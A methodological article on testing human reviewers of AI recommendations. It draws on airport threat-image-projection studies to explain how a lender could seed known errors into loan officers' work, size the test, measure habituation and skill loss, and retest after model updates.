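Airports have planted known cases in live work for at least twenty years. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, but these are too rare to show how good a screener is. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of about 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was one of the inserted images.

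Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 projected threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They wanted to find out how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 projections per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training.

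Screeners who did better on projected threats also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of these items, which was lower than their average for projected threats. An airport can therefore use the projections to compare screeners, but shouldn't take the score as the share of real threats they would catch.

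This is good evidence that an organisation can run such a test at scale during normal work, but it isn't evidence about AI oversight, because the X-ray machines in the study had no automatic explosive detection for screeners to accept or override. The system also provided no usable false-alarm rate. A lender that copied only this part of the method would learn how often its officers catch errors, but not how often they override correct recommendations.

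### Seeding errors without harming anyone

Missing a fictional gun harms nobody, because the gun isn't in the bag. A screener who spots it must inspect the image again with the gun removed, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

Testing officers with a wrong recommendation on a live loan application is risky, because an officer who accepts it might refuse a real applicant. The safest method is to copy closed applications whose right answers the lender already knows, change the applicants' identifying details, and put the copies in the officers' queue with wrong recommendations. Nobody is waiting for a decision on the copies. Someone outside the officers' team keeps a list of them, and the software blocks any letter, payment or credit search they would trigger. If officers normally telephone employers, the number on each copy should reach the people running the test.

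Some organisations can't make a convincing copy of a case and have to put the wrong recommendation on a live one. The software must then keep the reviewer's decision from taking effect, tell the reviewer about the test, and restore the real recommendation before anyone decides the case again. Where a delay could itself cause harm, as in emergency medicine, it is safer to test reviewers on old cases in a practice session.

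At nine minutes per file, twenty seeded files a week would take the four officers three hours in total. The lender must leave these files out of its business statistics and any data it uses to retrain the model. Telling officers the answers immediately, as airports do, may help them improve, but the test then measures how officers perform with regular feedback. A lender that wants to measure its current arrangement should wait until the test is over to give them the answers.

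### What to randomise

The lender can use the silent record to compare its officers with the AI, so it doesn't need to leave any applicant without review. If it wants to compare two ways of reviewing, such as judging before or after seeing the recommendation, its software should assign each file to one of them at random. If managers assigned the files, they might send the difficult ones to whichever method they trusted more.

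A lender's officers who are on the loop open only the 50 files that the system flags. Sending them another 50 each week, chosen at random from the files that nobody normally reads, would show how often the system is wrong about those files.

### How many cases the test needs

To estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the lender needs about this many errors:

1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *d*²

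For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the lender needs 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 errors. If 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, about 1,920 ordinary files would contain 96 errors. The loan desk would receive that many files within two weeks, but the panel would have to judge all of them to find the errors. If the lender seeded 20 errors a week, it would have 96 in about five weeks and would already know the correct answers. A margin of five points would require four times as many errors.

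Suppose officers correct 48 of the 96 seeded errors and have a wrong-override rate of 3% on ordinary files, based on the panel's verdicts. The lender applies these two rates to the AI's normal accuracy, using the formula given earlier, and gets the running example's net loss of 3.5 decisions per 1,000 files. It shouldn't add the seeded files to its accuracy figures, because it chose how many to include.

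The true catch rate could plausibly be between 40% and 60%, so even if the 3% is exact, the net effect could range from 8.5 decisions lost to 1.5 gained. If both mistakes cost the same, the test doesn't show whether review helps. But if a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrong override, review saves between 171.5 and 271.5 times the cost of a wrong override, and the lender can stop collecting data.

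Comparing two ways of reviewing takes more files. Suppose the lender wants to know whether shortening reviews lowers accuracy from 95% to 93%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, known as 80% power, with the usual 5% significance level. Each arm, meaning each group of randomly assigned files, then needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.02²

or about 2,200 files. The two arms together would take the desk about four and a half weeks.

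Comparing reviewed decisions with the AI's alone takes fewer files because the lender has both decisions for each file. If officers corrected 25 errors and overturned 45 right answers per 1,000 files, which is also a loss of two percentage points, about 1,370 files would be enough to detect it. The panel would have to judge fewer than 100 of them, because the two decisions differ only where officers overrode the AI. However, detecting the loss of 3.5 decisions per 1,000 in the running example would take about 34,000 files, or eight months of work.

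These calculations treat each file as separate evidence. If the lender assigns officers instead of files to the two methods, the number of officers matters more than the number of files. With only two officers using each method, a difference might only show that one pair was better at the job.

### Officers who meet the system every day

A short test might measure officers' decisions only while the system is new to them. In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi recommended measuring four effects in trials where people use the same algorithm repeatedly. The table applies them to week 12 of an imaginary trial at a large lender.

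| Effect | Which officers it compares | Share of right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Seeing recommendations for the first time, against never having seen them | 94% − 90% = +4 points |
| Habituation | Seeing them since week 1, against seeing them for the first time | 92% − 94% = −2 points |
| Global | Seeing them since week 1, against never having seen them | 92% − 90% = +2 points |
| Skilling | Losing them after 11 weeks, against never having seen them | 88% − 90% = −2 points |

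The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Most trials are designed to measure only this total, which here would hide the loss of half the original benefit. The negative skilling effect means that officers now make worse decisions without the system than they would if they had never used it.

If early harm were followed by improvement, Wang and Baiocchi would suggest giving officers realistic practice before they use the system on real cases. If an early benefit fades, they suggest interviewing people to learn whether they have begun to accept all of the system's output or to ignore it.

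All four effects compare officers with and without AI, so they measure augmentation. The lender can find out what review adds to the AI by comparing the same decisions with the silent record. If the AI alone is right 95% of the time throughout, review lowers accuracy by one percentage point when the system is new to the officers and by three points once they are used to it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to separate the effects. Some officers always see the recommendations and some never do, while others start or stop seeing them at different times. A trial with five periods has ten such schedules, so it needs at least ten officers, and many more for precise results. Officers may influence one another's opinion of the system, in which case the lender would have to assign whole branches to each schedule.

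Randomly hiding the recommendation on half of each officer's files is simpler but, as in the Dane County bail trial, what officers learn from the system may affect their decisions on the other half too. Officers also get only half the exposure they would have in normal use. Suppose that full exposure would eventually make the officers in the running example two percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. Their catch rate would fall from 50% to 48% and their wrong-override rate from 3% to 1%, so accuracy would rise from 94.65% to 96.45%. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial with half the exposure would show only half of this change, so it would underestimate the gain in accuracy by 0.9 points and the fall in the catch rate by one point.

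A trial that shows officers fewer recommendations than they would see in permanent use can overstate or understate the benefit of permanent use. It will overstate the benefit if officers follow the system less each time they see it make a mistake, and understate it if they gradually learn which recommendations to trust.

The more complicated trial isn't always worth running. In simulations of growing automation bias where past exposure had a strong influence, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each case. Where the influence was weak, it needed more than about 3,700. A desk with four officers can't run it usefully, but it can track the catch rate for seeded errors each month, drawing the errors at random from the same pool so that they don't become easier or harder.

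### How the results can mislead

Telling officers that some files are tests, but not which ones, is fair to them, but it may make them more careful than usual, so the test may overstate how many errors they normally catch. The same concern applies to the airport screeners, who knew that the system was monitoring them. The lender can check whether officers spend longer on ordinary files after the announcement than before it. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may help officers notice them, so the catch rate may fall if the lender stops. A less predictable check, which the ICO lists as an option, is "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information.

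Seeded errors may also be too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images containing projected threats. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. They found such faults in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

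*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 83 screeners were more likely to spot threats that lay at an odd angle to the other objects. But the effect on the airport's overall results was small. The researchers estimated that without this fault, screeners would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

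Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large collection of threats representative of those screeners need to find. A lender can build its collection from mistakes its own model has made, and should keep replacing the examples. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images.

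Ground truth can be biased as well as late. If the panel members are former loan officers who share the officers' distrust of self-employed applicants, they will count unfair refusals as corrections. The lender can check for this by giving a second panel the same files without the applicant's name, age, address or type of employment. If the second panel approves many more of the self-employed applicants, the lender should find out why before it relies on the first panel's answers.

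An average catch rate of 50% might come from four officers who catch 25%, 50%, 50% and 75% of errors. If 96 seeded errors are split evenly among them, each officer sees only 24, and a result of 50% for one officer has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which is too wide to justify disciplining anyone. At five seeded errors per officer a week, reducing each officer's margin to 10 points would take about 19 weeks.

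The average can also hide a weakness with one kind of file. If only three of the 96 errors involve forged payslips, the lender learns almost nothing about how well reviewers catch forgeries. It can include more forgeries in the test, but it should report their catch rate separately. If it also wants an overall rate, it has to weight each kind of error by its share of errors in normal work.

Missing records can spoil an otherwise sound test. Managers at US airports must check screeners' results on projected threats every month, and screeners who miss their target need remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's audit office, GAO. But GAO found that individual airports had not sent complete results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited the government's ability to use the results to improve training. A lender should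 check in the first week that every file has a complete log entry.

### Testing again after a model update

A catch rate applies only to the group of officers and the version of the model it was measured on. Wang and Baiocchi's methods assume that the algorithm stays the same during a trial, so the lender should postpone updates until the test is over. Before switching to a new version, it can run that version in the background for a few weeks while officers continue to see the old one's recommendations. The panel can then judge the files on which the two versions disagree, both to learn which version is more accurate and to collect new mistakes to use as seeded errors.

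A better model also needs a new test, because it leaves officers fewer errors to correct. If an update raised the AI's accuracy from 95% to 97% and the officers' two rates stayed the same, the net loss would grow from 3.5 decisions per 1,000 files to about 14. The lender would also need 3,200 ordinary files, instead of 1,920, to find 96 errors, so seeding becomes more useful as the model improves.

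The lender should also repeat the test at fixed intervals, even when it hasn't updated anything, because applicants and their circumstances change. It can't rely on officers to report that the model has got worse, since most physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment did not.
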